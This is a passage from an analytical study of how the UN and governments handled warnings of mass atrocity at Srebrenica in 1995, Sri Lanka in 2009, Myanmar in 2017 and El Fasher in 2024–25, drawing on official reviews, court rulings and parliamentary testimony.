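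That evening Akashi and Janvier ordered Dutchbat to block the roads into the town. They warned the Serbs that NATO would attack them if they attacked the blocking position. The UN command in Sarajevo sent UN headquarters in Zagreb a written request for air support, with a list of targets, to be kept ready until needed. But the Serbs could go around the position, and they later tried to. Annan thought the Serbs might have taken the warning to mean that NATO would use air power only to protect the UN. Karremans now doubted that aircraft would help, because the Serbs could retaliate with artillery from the north.

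Some of the people Annan's staff consulted said that Dutchbat asked for air support again on the morning of 10 July, when the Serbs fired on its vehicles. Annan found no written record of this, and several officers did not remember it. However, NIOD's *Srebrenica* lists a third request that day, and a fourth in the evening.

The evening request came when Serb infantry appeared on a ridge above the town. Commanders in Tuzla and Sarajevo approved it. Janvier's staff told him that aircraft could be ready within an hour and could fly at night, but he decided to wait until morning. He worried that pilots might hit the Dutch in the dark, and he thought ground troops could stop infantry better than aircraft could. Karremans, the commander on the spot, had sent word that his position could still hold and that he wanted aircraft ready at six in the morning. This delay is easier to defend than the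 earlier refusals because Karremans agreed with it.

Around midnight, Karremans told Bosniak leaders that NATO would launch a massive air strike at six in the morning unless the Serbs withdrew, and that Bosniak fighters should keep away from the front line. But UN headquarters in Zagreb had arranged only for close air support to be on call. By seven, Dutch soldiers were in their bunkers expecting bombs, while headquarters was still waiting for word that the Serb attack had resumed.

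Dutchbat apparently sent a request at 7.45, when it learned that no strikes were coming, and then another. The second may have been delayed in Tuzla for half an hour. Accounts differ on whether the request was incomplete, the form was wrong or the fax line was broken. It reached Sarajevo at about ten, and officers there asked for more targets before sending it on. Meanwhile the aircraft, in the air since six, had to return to Italy to refuel.

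The Serbs attacked again at about eleven. Akashi approved close air support at 12.17. He used the form that the headquarters in Sarajevo had submitted on 9 July, so the headquarters in Zagreb had not needed that morning's paperwork.

At about 14.40 two aircraft dropped a total of two bombs on what the pilots thought were Serb vehicles. The Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch hostages and shell the refugees if the bombing continued. The Dutch defence minister, Joris Voorhoeve, telephoned Akashi and asked him to stop the bombing, and Akashi did. By Annan's count, officials had turned down at least three requests for air support before the town fell, and possibly five.

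### Foreseeing the attack and foreseeing the killing

There was little warning of the attack before 6 July. UN observers thought the area was calmer than in previous weeks and recorded only six detonations around Srebrenica on 5 July. Annan's staff found just two people who remembered any signs of an attack. One was an aid worker who saw tanks and heavy weapons near the enclave on 4 July. He sent the message "Say hello to Ibrahim", a code phrase he had arranged with a colleague in the town, and it reached Dutchbat. Annan wrote that the UN had no advance knowledge of the offensive and that he could not establish what member states knew.

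Serb documents suggest that the Serbs did not at first intend to take the whole enclave. Serb officials later said they decided to continue when they saw that UNPROFOR would not or could not stop them. On 9 July, UN military observers wrote that the Serbs' aims might be widening because the UN's response had been "almost non-existent", and that the Serbs could now overrun the enclave if they wished. This was a credible warning, two days before the town fell, and it implied that each refusal of air support made the town's capture more likely.

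Warnings of mass killing were older and vaguer. In April 1993 Sadako Ogata, the UN High Commissioner for Refugees, wrote that people in Srebrenica saw "no other prospect than death" if they stayed. A Security Council delegation that visited later that month thought the disarmament agreement had probably prevented a massacre. So officials had considered a massacre possible. But in Annan's account of July 1995, the officers handling requests for air support discussed tanks, targets and the safety of their troops, with no sign that they expected thousands of executions.

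More specific evidence appeared after the town fell. On 12 July the Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, demanded to see every man aged 17 to 60, and his troops began separating men from their families outside the Dutch base. Dutchbat's deputy commander protested but accepted an assurance that the Serbs would only question the men as prisoners of war. He also insisted on a list of the men so that the Red Cross and others could track them, and a civilian wrote down 239 names.

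Annan concluded that the Dutch soldiers did not know executions would follow, but that they saw "sinister indications" and failed to report them fully. Fuller and faster reports might have saved some lives. The Dutch supreme court took a harsher view, finding that the soldiers knew men sent off the base faced a real risk of violence and death, according to DutchNews' *Supreme court reduces Dutch state liability over Srebrenica massacre* (2019). Both findings could be right, since a soldier can recognise a serious danger to the men in front of him without foreseeing 8,000 murders.

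By the time these signs appeared, the Serbs controlled the town and had surrounded the refugees. Air support had a better chance of working earlier, when the warning was about an attack.

### Did caution protect the peacekeepers?

Officials had good reason to fear retaliation. After NATO attacked Serb forces around Goražde, another safe area, in April 1994, the Serbs took 150 peacekeepers hostage. They took more hostages after NATO strikes near Pale in May 1995. Annan wrote that he and his colleagues also feared entering the war without the Council's authority, losing control once bombing began, and disrupting aid deliveries.

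These arguments are strongest for the afternoon of 11 July. Voorhoeve later said that more bombing would have been pointless because the enclave had already fallen. He contrasted Mladić's 2,000 men and six tanks with 150 Dutch soldiers who had no tanks and were surrounded by 35,000 refugees (DutchNews, 2015).

The arguments against bombing are much weaker for 6 July, when the Serbs held none of Dutchbat's soldiers. Despite the UN's restraint that day, the Serbs captured peacekeepers post by post over the next three days, so waiting made bombing more dangerous and less effective. Bombing on the first day might also have led to hostage-taking, and Janvier counted 900 potential hostages across the eastern enclaves. But Annan judged that even the narrowest reading of the mandate clearly justified close air support, since Serb tanks were firing on UN posts. Unlike in Rwanda, officials could not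 plausibly argue that the mandate forbade it. Annan also thought officials had been wrong to say publicly that air power was a last resort, because the Serbs could plan around that.

Another explanation is that governments had secretly given up air power. DutchNews (2015) reported a claim by the Dutch television programme Argos that the United States, France and Britain decided in May 1995 to cancel air strikes without telling the Dutch. Annan found no evidence that Janvier or anyone else had traded air power for the release of hostages. Even if correct, the Argos claim would not by itself explain the refusals of close air support before Akashi eventually approved it.

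Survivors' lawyers at Van Diepen Van der Kroef (2007) alleged that the Dutch state had obstructed close air support. Voorhoeve's call on 11 July is some evidence for this. But the evening before, his government had apparently told Janvier that it would accept whatever he decided, even if the Serbs retaliated against the hostages.

### Impartiality

On the morning of 10 July an explosion sent a Dutch armoured vehicle off the road. A Dutch officer assumed that Bosniaks had thrown a grenade. By 13.00 he had corrected himself and blamed a Serb tank, but only the grenade account reached the Security Council. A Secretariat official also told the Council that the shelling of the town had stopped, although it had resumed. He did not mention the requests for aircraft. One member asked him to check the story about the vehicle, but apparently nobody did.

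Annan suspected that some of these errors came from a habit of assuming that both sides were equally to blame. Peacekeepers need to be impartial when they monitor a peace that two armies have agreed to, but in Bosnia there was no peace to monitor, and one side was trying to remove a population. The United Nations report describes this as "an institutional ideology of impartiality even when confronted with attempted genocide". Annan doubted, though, that better information would have changed the Council's response much, because many members had their own sources.

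### The Dutch rulings

Survivors and relatives sued the UN and the Netherlands. In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the UN was immune. The next year the court held the Dutch state responsible for the deaths of three men whom Dutchbat had turned away, according to JURIST's *Dutch high court holds state liable for 3 deaths during Srebrenica massacre* (2013). Amnesty International's *Netherlands* called this the first time a government had been held accountable for the conduct of its troops under a UN mandate.

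A larger case involved about 350 men whom Dutchbat made leave its base on 13 July. In 2017 the Court of Appeal in The Hague held the state liable for 30% of their relatives' losses (Rechtspraak, *The Netherlands partially liable for losses of Mothers of Srebrenica*, 2017). The supreme court reduced this to 10% in 2019. These percentages estimate the men's lost chance of survival, not the Netherlands' share of the blame for the massacre. The supreme court judges reasoned that the Serbs would probably have found the men anyway and that effective outside help was unlikely (WJCT, *Dutch Troops Were 10% Liable In Srebrenica Massacre, Supreme Court Says*).

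Both Dutch courts rejected liability for Dutchbat's actions before the evacuation began on 12 July. Europe Diplomatic Magazine explains that the battalion was operating under the UN's responsibility until then, so its acts counted as the UN's. The refusals of air support all came before the evacuation, and the courts held nobody liable for them.

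## Sri Lanka, 2009, and Myanmar, 2017: access against speaking out

In the first months of 2009 the Sri Lankan army defeated the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), a rebel movement that had fought since the late 1970s for a separate Tamil state. The war ended in the northern Wanni region, where more than 300,000 civilians were living in a shrinking strip of rebel territory. The army shelled the strip. The LTTE fired from among the civilians and shot people who tried to leave. In Rwanda and Bosnia, UN officials had argued about what their troops could do. The UN had no troops in Sri Lanka, only aid workers and the information they had. A small group of these workers kept a careful count of the dead while the killing went on, and most of their superiors opposed publishing it.

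UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon later asked Charles Petrie, a former UN official, to review the UN's conduct. Petrie's panel examined about 7,000 documents, and the United Nations (2012) released the panel's report with several passages blacked out. TamilNet's *Blacked-out Portions of Charles Petrie's Report* (2015) reproduces the hidden text, much of which records what senior officials said in closed meetings. The report identifies officials only by title, but Human Rights Watch's *UN* names three of them: Vijay Nambiar, Ban's chef de cabinet (chief of staff); John Holmes, the head of humanitarian affairs; and Neil Buhne, the resident coordinator, who led the UN's work inside Sri Lanka.

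### Leaving the Wanni

On 3 September 2008, artillery shells landed near UN compounds in Kilinochchi, the main town in rebel territory. UN staff believed that government forces had fired the shells. That night the army told two UN agencies in writing that it could not guarantee the safety of aid workers in the Wanni. Five days later, a large majority of the UN's agency heads in Sri Lanka chose to withdraw.

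People in Kilinochchi begged UN staff to stay. They warned that once the foreigners had gone, the government would start bombing the town and make it very difficult to supply the Wanni from outside, and nobody would be left to bear witness. The warnings were credible and largely right, and they came from people with an obvious interest in keeping the UN there. Government aircraft damaged the empty UN offices on 3 October.

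Buhne wrote to the foreign minister on 12 September to say how much he appreciated the minister's response and that the UN was doing its best to follow the government's advice. Most UN staff thought the advice was a ploy to remove observers. Petrie found that nobody seemed to have questioned the logic of leaving because of a safety warning from the government whose forces were the main danger.

The UN had a case for leaving. According to a senior official, the bombing of its offices in Algiers the previous December had made its security staff more cautious. The International Committee of the Red Cross moved to another town in the Wanni and kept working, but the UN's security department reportedly thought that town was too close to the LTTE's headquarters. Many of the UN's Sri Lankan employees stayed behind because the LTTE would not let their families leave.

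The UN then tried to supply the region by road, sending eleven convoys between October 2008 and January 2009. Its food deliveries fell from about 20% of what people needed to almost nothing by May.

### Counting the dead

The last convoy entered the Wanni on 16 January, where shelling, mostly by the government, trapped it for two weeks. Two international staff members who had volunteered to stay with it returned to Colombo, the capital, with documents and eyewitness accounts of shells killing civilians. The UN had no procedure for using such testimony. A few staff in Colombo created one on their own initiative, with Buhne's support, and called themselves the Crisis Operations Group.

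The group required three independent sources for each death or injury. The journalist Lee, in *From Sri Lanka Report, UN Outright Removed Over 5,000 Dead & Summary*, quotes a line missing from the final version of Petrie's report. According to that line, the group at one point had reports of 5,687 deaths and had confirmed 1,964 of them. The confirmed count was therefore a minimum, and it fell further behind as the war got worse, because heavier shelling made it harder to reach people and find three sources.

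According to the International Crisis Group, the UN had counted 7,721 people killed and 18,479 injured since August 2008 by 13 May, when collecting information became too difficult. Most of the deaths it counted occurred between late January and late April.

### How officials handled the count

The first results were ready within days. On 7 February Buhne wrote to the government that at least 3,700 civilians had been killed or injured between 20 January and 5 February, including more than 1,000 dead. According to the data, government fire had caused most of the casualties, but he wrote only that fire from both sides had probably caused them, and that this had happened despite the government's best efforts. He added that in the coming days the UN would voice its concerns without giving the specifics. The foreign minister summoned him within hours, denied that civilians were dying and told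 the UN to re-examine its methods.

A visiting official from the UN's political affairs department took the figures more seriously. A colleague remembered him saying that the UN would be complicit if it did not act on them. The official put them in a report to his chief on 9 February and called the information reliable, so headquarters in New York had a specific estimate within three weeks of the first convoy testimony.

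On 27 February Holmes told Security Council members that at least dozens of people were dying each day. He gave no totals, and did not mention that government fire appeared to have caused most of the deaths or that many were in "no-fire zones", where the government had told civilians to go. On 9 March Buhne and some agency heads told foreign diplomats in Colombo that at least 2,683 people had died and 7,241 had been injured since 20 January. They described the LTTE's crimes in detail, including its recruitment of children as young as 12, but left out an already prepared sheet showing which side had caused the casualties.

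The decisive argument took place three days later in the Policy Committee, where the Secretary-General meets the heads of the main UN departments and agencies. Navi Pillay, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, wanted to publish the figures and refer to possible war crimes. According to the passages that TamilNet reproduces, several department heads and Buhne would not stand by the numbers and said they were "not verified". Someone else at the meeting suggested that Ban cite the estimates himself, because his statements on Sri Lanka seemed softer than those on other conflicts. The next day Nambiar, Holmes and Buhne each wrote to Pillay's office asking it to remove the casualty figures and the reference to possible crimes. One message in the hidden passages warned that mentioning war crimes would be controversial and perhaps unhelpful.

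Pillay's office published its statement on 14 March without substantive changes. Diplomats who wanted the UN to speak publicly had also leaked the briefing papers from 9 March. The government knew that senior UN officials disagreed and used their words to discredit the statement. This disagreement damaged the warning more than the government's denials could have alone. The government announced that Buhne could not confirm the figures, and the UN's own website in Sri Lanka carried a clarification from Holmes that they came from an internal document that nobody could fully and independently assess.

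Officials also compromised on the number of living people. The government insisted that about 70,000 civilians remained in the Wanni. UN staff believed there were up to 350,000, but the UN planned aid for 200,000, and staff told Petrie that they had lowered their estimates to get closer to the government's. Almost 280,000 people eventually came out alive. The low figure made small food deliveries look adequate, and it later helped the government dismiss high estimates of the dead.

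### What silence bought

Keeping quiet can save lives when criticism would end access to people who need help. UN officials in Sri Lanka had reason to fear this. The government had used visas to punish staff who criticised it, and had forced out earlier resident coordinators or threatened to. Expulsion was a risk in other countries too. On 4 March 2009, Sudan expelled 13 foreign aid organisations after the International Criminal Court ordered its president's arrest.

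The argument was reasonable in October 2008, when the UN was negotiating weekly convoys, but by March there were no convoys to protect. Officials then gave other reasons for restraint. They wanted to reach people who had escaped the Wanni, and they were negotiating a pause in the fighting so that more could leave. The government tightly restricted access to the camps where it held the survivors, and the UN never got a pause long enough to move civilians to safety. Nobody can know whether open criticism would have made things worse, but the UN had very little access left to lose.

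Calling issues "political" also helped keep this trade-off out of discussion. Some staff in Colombo and New York separated "humanitarian" work from "political" issues, which at various times included who was killing civilians, how many had died and how many were in the Wanni. Petrie concluded that an issue became political when raising it would anger the government. He called the wider habit a "culture of trade-offs", in which officials treated duties as dilemmas. He argued that the UN had enough separate agencies and mandates for some to negotiate over aid while others condemned the killing.

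### Who was supposed to decide

Buhne was at once resident coordinator, humanitarian coordinator, head of the UN Development Programme's office and the senior official for staff security. Anything he said about the shelling could endanger the convoys and employees he was responsible for. In early 2009 he stopped inviting his human rights adviser to key meetings. He reported to New York through the Development Programme, which did not see advising him on violations of the laws of war as its job.

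Responsibility in New York was no clearer. Nambiar led on Sri Lanka while also running Ban's office. Holmes was the most visible official, and the head of political affairs was involved too. A working group shared information but made no decisions, and Nambiar did not attend. The Policy Committee discussed Sri Lanka once during the last nine months of the war. Pillay had the clearest mandate on human rights, but no authority over the UN's operations in the country. The special adviser on preventing genocide told the government that he would not speak out.

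No one was responsible for deciding whether the figures were good enough to publish. Nambiar relied on Holmes's view that they were unverified, although neither man had clearly taken responsibility for the UN's response to violations. The staff who had collected the data, and could have explained how they checked it, worked several levels below the people who rejected it.

### The death toll and the officials' defence

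Estimates of the number of civilians killed differ widely. Some government sources put it well below 10,000. A panel of experts that Ban appointed in 2010 cited credible sources who thought it could have been as many as 40,000, and Petrie mentions credible information that more than 70,000 people were unaccounted for. A submission to Sri Lanka's commission put the number unaccounted for at 146,679, by subtracting the number of people registered outside the Wanni by July 2009 from local officials' population count of October 2008. This method counts people who left unregistered as missing, and it relies on a population figure that the LTTE had long had reasons to exaggerate. Sri Lanka's Ministry of External Affairs dismissed the allegations against the government in Petrie's report as unsubstantiated and biased.

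The criticised officials said they could not publish figures they had no way of verifying. Their defence is weakened because they did not apply the same standard to both sides. Petrie found that the UN repeatedly accused the LTTE of killing civilians and holding them hostage, using information that staff had checked in the same way as those figures.

Several officials also argued that they had often spoken of thousands of deaths and that exact numbers would have changed little. Some thought condemning heavy weapons was enough, since the government was almost the only side using them. They may be right about the numbers, but officials put far less pressure on a government by saying that shelling is killing thousands of people than by publicly attributing the shelling to that government.

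The hardest objection to answer is that the Security Council was divided. Its members never agreed to put Sri Lanka on the agenda and held only informal meetings without minutes. Some of Ban's advisers therefore thought that calling a formal meeting under Article 99 was unrealistic, and that he needed protection from taking positions that member states would not support. But by early February a small group of elected members wanted a formal discussion, and the lack of information from the Secretariat was one reason they could not build support for it. Some members said they had begun to rely on Human Rights Watch for information. The officials treated the Council's lack of interest as fixed, even though their own briefings were contributing to it.

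The experts' panel thought that publishing the casualty figures would have strengthened calls to protect civilians, according to extracts in Sri Lanka Brief's *In Sri Lanka, UN Allowed Sabotage of its Report*. That is probably correct, but publication is much less likely to have stopped an army close to winning a 30-year war against an organisation that many governments classed as terrorist.

### Human Rights up Front

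On the day he released the review, Ban accepted that the UN had failed and promised that a senior team would advise him on what to change (Ban, 2012, *Statement on the Internal Review Panel Report on Sri Lanka*). In late 2013 he launched Human Rights up Front, an internal plan meant to make the whole organisation act earlier on signs of serious abuse.

The plan stated that protecting people from such abuse was part of every staff member's job, including in development and aid agencies, and staff received training on this. Resident coordinators were to raise human rights concerns with their country teams and with governments, and headquarters was to support them when they did. Senior officials from the political, human rights, development and humanitarian departments began meeting regularly to review countries at risk. They could send difficult cases to a Senior Action Group under Jan Eliasson,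 the Deputy Secretary-General. The plan also called for franker briefings to member states, small teams to reinforce country offices, and a shared system for information on violations.

This addressed much of what had gone wrong in Colombo. There would now be a channel for testimony like that from the last convoy, and a resident coordinator who raised it could cite an instruction from the Secretary-General.

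But Petrie had also recommended that one senior official ideally have direct overall responsibility for the response to each crisis, and that the human rights office oversee the legal side from New York. Ban's plan relied mainly on committees instead. It did not specify who would decide if the resident coordinator wanted to protect access and the human rights office wanted to speak publicly. It set no threshold at which the Secretariat had to publish what it knew or brief the Council, and no default action if senior officials failed to agree. Member states had not voted for the plan, so it had little money of its own and depended on the Secretary-General's continued interest.

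### The warnings in Myanmar

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar, and the government denies most of them citizenship. On 25 August 2017 Rohingya militants attacked about 30 police posts and an army base. The army responded by killing civilians and burning villages, and more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. UN investigators later described 10,000 deaths as a conservative estimate.

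UN officials had seen a smaller version of this ten months earlier. After militants killed nine police officers in October 2016, an army operation drove tens of thousands of Rohingya across the border. The UN human rights office interviewed more than 200 of them in Bangladesh and reported in February 2017 that crimes against humanity had very likely been committed. The office made the report public and said who was responsible, which the UN had almost never done in Sri Lanka.

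More specific warnings followed. Richard Horsey, an independent analyst, wrote a review for the UN's Myanmar office that spring. According to an October 2017 Guardian report, he predicted a serious deterioration within six months and urged the UN to make contingency plans. On 11 August, two weeks before the attacks, Yanghee Lee, the UN's special rapporteur on Myanmar, publicly expressed alarm that the army had flown a battalion into Rakhine.

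### Two strategies and no decision

António Guterres, who succeeded Ban in January 2017, later asked Gert Rosenthal, a former foreign minister of Guatemala, to examine the UN's record in Myanmar from 2010 to 2018. Rosenthal's report of May 2019 described two competing approaches. Some officials, including the UN's leadership in the country, favoured quiet diplomacy and hoped that development aid and good relations with the authorities would gradually reduce tensions in Rakhine. Others, especially in the human rights office, wanted public criticism.

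Quiet diplomacy was easier to defend in Myanmar than in Sri Lanka. The country was emerging from decades of military rule, and an elected civilian government had taken office in 2016. Public criticism might have weakened that government against the generals. Aid agencies also needed official permission to reach some 140,000 people, mostly Rohingya, whom violence in 2012 had driven into camps. But treatment of the Rohingya got worse while the UN waited for development to help, and the civilian government did not control the army.

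Rosenthal found no common strategy, even at the top of the UN. Those negotiating and those criticising each followed their own mandate and answered to their own superiors, so neither side had to give way. Only the Secretary-General clearly outranked everyone involved. Petrie had imagined different parts of the UN negotiating and criticising at the same time, and in Myanmar they did, but nobody had planned how the two efforts would fit together.

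The timing made a decision less likely. Ban's special adviser on Myanmar was Nambiar, who had opposed publishing the casualty figures in 2009. His post lapsed at the end of 2016, and the UN had no replacement until 2018. Eliasson left when Ban did. According to a September 2017 BBC report, a memo written for Guterres that April called the UN in Myanmar "glaringly dysfunctional". After the memo, the UN arranged to replace its resident coordinator, but the government rejected the proposed successor, and the coordinator was still in post when the killing began.

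Rosenthal treated the failure as collective and also blamed the Security Council for giving the Secretariat too little support. Sixteen organisations objected to treating responsibility as only collective, and wanted Guterres to hold individuals to account as well as reform the system. In their letter to him, which Human Rights Watch (2019) published, they described a failure to stop the violence or even draw attention to it. Human Rights Watch recalled that the UN had promised after Sri Lanka never to ignore atrocities again.

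### A flaw in the design or a failure to apply it?

There is evidence for both. Under Human Rights up Front, country leaders were supposed to raise abuses and headquarters was supposed to support them. In Myanmar, the country leadership favoured restraint, and headquarters tolerated this for years. The plan also lost its main sponsors eight months before the attacks. A supporter of the plan can fairly say that officials never followed its central instruction.

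The early steps worked better than they had in Sri Lanka, though. Staff noticed the danger, investigators published their findings, and the dispute reached the Secretary-General's office months before the attacks. Guterres wrote to the Security Council on 2 September 2017, eight days after they began, whereas Ban never used Article 99 to call a meeting during the Sri Lankan war. But nobody made a decision between January and August, and the plan had never assigned that decision to anyone or set a date for it. More enthusiastic officials might have made up for this, but the plan's design is more to blame, because a procedure that depends on enthusiasm is weakest when a new leader arrives with other priorities.

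A united UN might still have failed to restrain the army. China was likely to shield Myanmar in the Security Council, and the generals had shown little concern for foreign opinion. Agreement would have helped more with things the UN controlled, such as preparing for mass flight to Bangladesh or pressing Council members before the attacks.

### What remains in 2025 and 2026

Damplo and Saad spent nearly a year investigating Human Rights up Front for the Universal Rights Group, a think tank, and found that the Secretariat had given little clear or consistent information about how much of it survives. Many people inside and outside the UN told them that the initiative was dead or had changed beyond recognition. Some parts continued under Guterres, including the regular reviews of countries at risk. Resident coordinators stopped reporting through the Development Programme in 2019, which removed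 one of the problems in Buhne's job, but the office that now manages them is also a development office.

Money has become a bigger obstacle. Guterres launched a cost-cutting and reform programme called UN80 in 2025, and Global Issues' *UN80 Initiative* (2026) reports a 21% reduction in posts for 2026. ISHR, a human rights organisation in Geneva, argued in its own *UN80 Initiative* that the revised budget of September 2025 hit human rights disproportionately. According to figures on humanrightsdefenders.blog, the proposed cuts were about 15% for the human rights office, 12% for development and 13% for peace and security outside peacekeeping. The human rights office had published the casualty figures in 2009 and the warning about the Rohingya in 2017. In February 2026 Guterres said the UN's human rights system was in survival mode, as News On AIR's *UN Secretary-General Guterres warns that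 human rights are under unprecedented assault* (2026) reported.

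## El Fasher, 2024–25: warnings to Britain and the Security Council

On 26 October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, captured El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, after besieging it for about a year and a half. Over the next two days they killed thousands of civilians. The RSF grew out of the Janjaweed, militias that had committed genocide in Darfur alongside the army between 2003 and 2005.

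The most detailed warnings came from the Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale's school of public health, which combines satellite images with other remote sensing and public information to detect threats to civilians almost as they develop. Its director, Nathaniel Raymond, repeatedly briefed Britain's Foreign Office. He warned that El Fasher's fall would unleash "one of the single largest mass casualty events of the 21st century", as Sheera reported in *David Lammy 'Could Have Prevented Genocidal Massacre in Sudan'* (2026).

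Britain was an obvious government to warn because it has been the Security Council's "penholder" on Sudan since 2019, leading the drafting of resolutions and statements. *UK aid to Sudan*, a review by Britain's aid watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), describes this role as a platform for influencing the Council.

Most of the public evidence about the private briefings comes from a House of Commons hearing on 23 June 2026, transcribed in the International Development Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Raymond, who testified in a personal capacity, has an interest in how people judge his warnings, and nobody has published the British records of the meetings. But he gave the committee a written timeline and a draft cable. Kate Ferguson, co-director of the British charity Protection Approaches, had lobbied the same officials and told the committee that several of his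 dates matched hers.

### Spring 2024: phones in Abu Dhabi

By the spring of 2024 El Fasher was the last major city in Darfur under army control. The Yale lab later documented that the RSF systematically razed places near the city between 31 March and 12 June, according to Just Security's *Report Offers New Evidence of Starvation Crimes in Darfur*. In April Britain led negotiations on a Security Council press statement that urged both sides to de-escalate.

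On 15 May Raymond took more specific evidence to the Foreign Office. His lab had used commercial data to follow phones belonging to RSF members. One phone had travelled from Addis Ababa to Abu Dhabi in four hours, when no commercial flight connected the two cities and no aircraft had signalled its position on that route. Raymond inferred that a military aircraft had flown with its transponder off. Other phones that had recently been in RSF headquarters in Darfur went to shell companies in Abu Dhabi controlled by the RSF's operations chief. Raymond took this as a sign that the RSF was working directly with the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

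The UAE denies supporting the RSF, but Arab Center Washington DC's *How to Fail at Preventing Atrocities* calls it the RSF's main backer and reports that American intelligence shows the extent of its support. When Sudan accused the UAE of complicity in genocide at the International Court of Justice in 2025, the UAE called the case a publicity stunt. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the facts.

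Officials at the meeting asked Raymond to publish the phone data. As he understood it, the UAE was threatening Britain over any public confrontation, and the British government wanted someone else to produce the evidence. Publishing the data would have shown the RSF how the lab was tracking it, so the lab instead publicised weapons linked to the UAE. If Raymond's account is right, these officials had received the warning and believed it, since they are unlikely to have asked him to publish evidence they thought was worthless.

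The next day a minister answered an urgent question in the Commons about the risk of atrocities in El Fasher. He expressed grave concern and spoke of "civilians caught in the crossfire", according to Parallel Parliament (2024). Deaths in crossfire can be accidental, but Raymond had warned of deliberate killing.

### June 2024: resolution 2736 and a pause

On 13 June 2024 the Security Council adopted resolution 2736, which Britain had drafted. It demanded that the RSF halt the siege and asked the Secretary-General to recommend further ways to protect civilians. Ferguson credited the Foreign Office's atrocity prevention team and the extra staff sent to the Sudan desk while Andrew Mitchell was a minister.

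Raymond said the resolution worked for a while. According to a confidential source, the UAE told the RSF's leaders after the vote to pause their assault. As the source's report came in, the lab saw by satellite that RSF vehicles had stopped. Tens of thousands of civilians, possibly more than 100,000, left by truck, on foot and by donkey cart. Raymond called this their last chance to escape. He said the attack resumed once the UAE and the RSF concluded that nobody would enforce the resolution.

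Satellite images can show that vehicles stopped, but not why. The claim about the UAE's order rests on one unnamed source. Sudan's army reported killing the RSF's commander in El Fasher the day after the vote, which could also explain the halt. Still, the timing fits Raymond's account. If he is right, pressure through the Council got many people out of the city without any peacekeepers.

Mitchell had asked Ferguson and a colleague for a list of people he could call about Sudan and what he might say to them. Ferguson recalled that the government announced a general election just as they sent it. Election rules then stopped Mitchell from completing several steps he had already started. Ferguson thought the new Labour government arrived poorly prepared on Sudan, while Raymond saw no difference between the two governments.

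In November 2024 Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution on protecting civilians, which Britain had written with Sierra Leone. The other 14 members supported it.

### October 2024: the least ambitious option

That autumn, Foreign Office officials wrote an internal paper on how Britain could do more to protect Sudanese civilians. ICAI dates it to October 2024 and lists four options:

- establishing an international protection mechanism
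- supporting protection led by local people
- working on accountability and engaging with the armed groups
- increasing protection through humanitarian aid

The Foreign Office chose the fourth option, which ICAI called the least ambitious. It gave an extra £10 million to the International Committee of the Red Cross for work that included protection, and supported two smaller organisations that work on protection and mediation. Officials told ICAI they saw the value of the local option, but that an overstretched country team could not take on complicated new work. ICAI concluded that this had limited what Britain could do to protect people in Sudan.

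None of the rejected options would clearly have saved the city. An international mechanism would have needed the consent of the Security Council or the African Union, and Russia's veto suggests the Council would not have given it. The local option was more realistic. It could not have stopped an army with artillery and drones, but might have helped people shelter or get out.

It is still unclear who made the choice. At the June 2026 hearing, Jenny Chapman, the minister for Africa and development, said she could not remember ministers choosing anything less than the most ambitious option in a submission on Sudan. When an MP put ICAI's finding to her, she asked, "Was that put to Ministers?" Ferguson had already told the committee that if ministers made the choice, they had contradicted their public promises, and if officials made it without them, they had exceeded their authority. Chapman offered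 to correct the record if she was wrong. The committee followed up two days later in its *Correspondence to the Minister of State for International Development and Africa* (2026).

### January to April 2025: Zamzam

Zamzam was a camp for displaced people near El Fasher. Raymond's written evidence put its population at between 500,000 and a million.

In late January 2025 the Foreign Secretary, David Lammy, visited Sudanese refugees in Chad. His staff called Raymond because they could not get through to the White House and wanted other contacts. Raymond put them in touch with the State Department and told them on the same call that Zamzam camp was in urgent danger. He said people there were so weak after months of hunger that many would die in the desert if they had to run. Within about ten days the RSF had entered the camp and burned part of it, including the market.

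The RSF overran Zamzam in April, while Lammy was hosting an international conference on Sudan in London. Raymond said that many of those who fled died on the road, as he had feared. His lab knew of no British statement on the attack. He thought Lammy should have used the camera crews that had followed him to Chad to describe the danger and to threaten the RSF and its backer with specific consequences.

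The conference opened on 15 April. Kate Foster, the Foreign Office's Africa director, later defended it in the International Development Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). She had not expected the participants to agree a joint communiqué, and they did not, but the meeting raised several hundred million pounds and may have helped produce an American-led statement with regional powers that September. This does not address Raymond's complaint that the government had a specific warning about one camp and said nothing about it in time.

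### September 2025: the draft cable

By September the RSF had almost sealed El Fasher. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2025) reported the Yale lab's finding that civilians had "no safety in staying and no possibility of escape". Between 30 August and 10 September the lab identified more than 50 shelling incidents in one displacement camp, 22 of them strikes on a market. It also counted 190 new graves in a cemetery in less than six weeks.

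On 26 September, a month before the city fell, the lab briefed an officer at Britain's mission to the UN. The RSF was trying to get through the last minefield, its breaching vehicles were in position, and the armed groups defending the city alongside the army could no longer hold it. Raymond said the officer despaired at the lack of options from London, so his team wrote a cable for the officer to send, which they called the "five minutes to midnight" draft. In it, they urged the government to make contingency plans at once for genocidal killing. Raymond told the officer that Parliament would one day investigate, and that there should be a record that someone had passed the warning on. He believes the officer sent the cable but does not know.

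On 28 October, two days after the city fell, Foster told the committee that El Fasher was a risk that had "been coming over an extended period of time". Officials had prepared by letting aid organisations redirect British money as needs changed. When asked whether the government was sending its atrocity prevention specialists to the region, she said it was drawing on their expertise.

### "Warn once"

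Raymond told MPs that in 2024 the Foreign Office had instructed his team to warn only once that El Fasher was falling, and only when they were absolutely sure. Ferguson described being told much the same: "Don't cry wolf". The committee did not ask Chapman about these instructions.

The instruction has a sensible motive. Ministers have little time and soon stop listening to people who bring them the same alarm every month. Analysts who warn about every troop movement also make it harder to tell which one matters, as American officials found before the Tet offensive.

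But the rule suits a danger that either arrives on a certain day or does not, whereas a city under siege could fall in any month. Suppose El Fasher had a 10% chance of falling each month from May 2024. The chance that it would fall within 17 months was then 1 − 0.9¹⁷, or about 83%. An analyst could have correctly said in May 2024 that the city would very probably fall, without being nearly sure of any particular month, but under the rule she would have kept quiet until the last few weeks.

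By then, action could avert a much smaller share of the harm (e in the rule for when acting is worthwhile). In June 2024 people could leave by road, and outside pressure may have stopped the assault, but by September 2025 the exits were closed. Someone who can give only one warning will naturally wait until the evidence is strongest, which in a siege is when the attackers have reached the last minefield.

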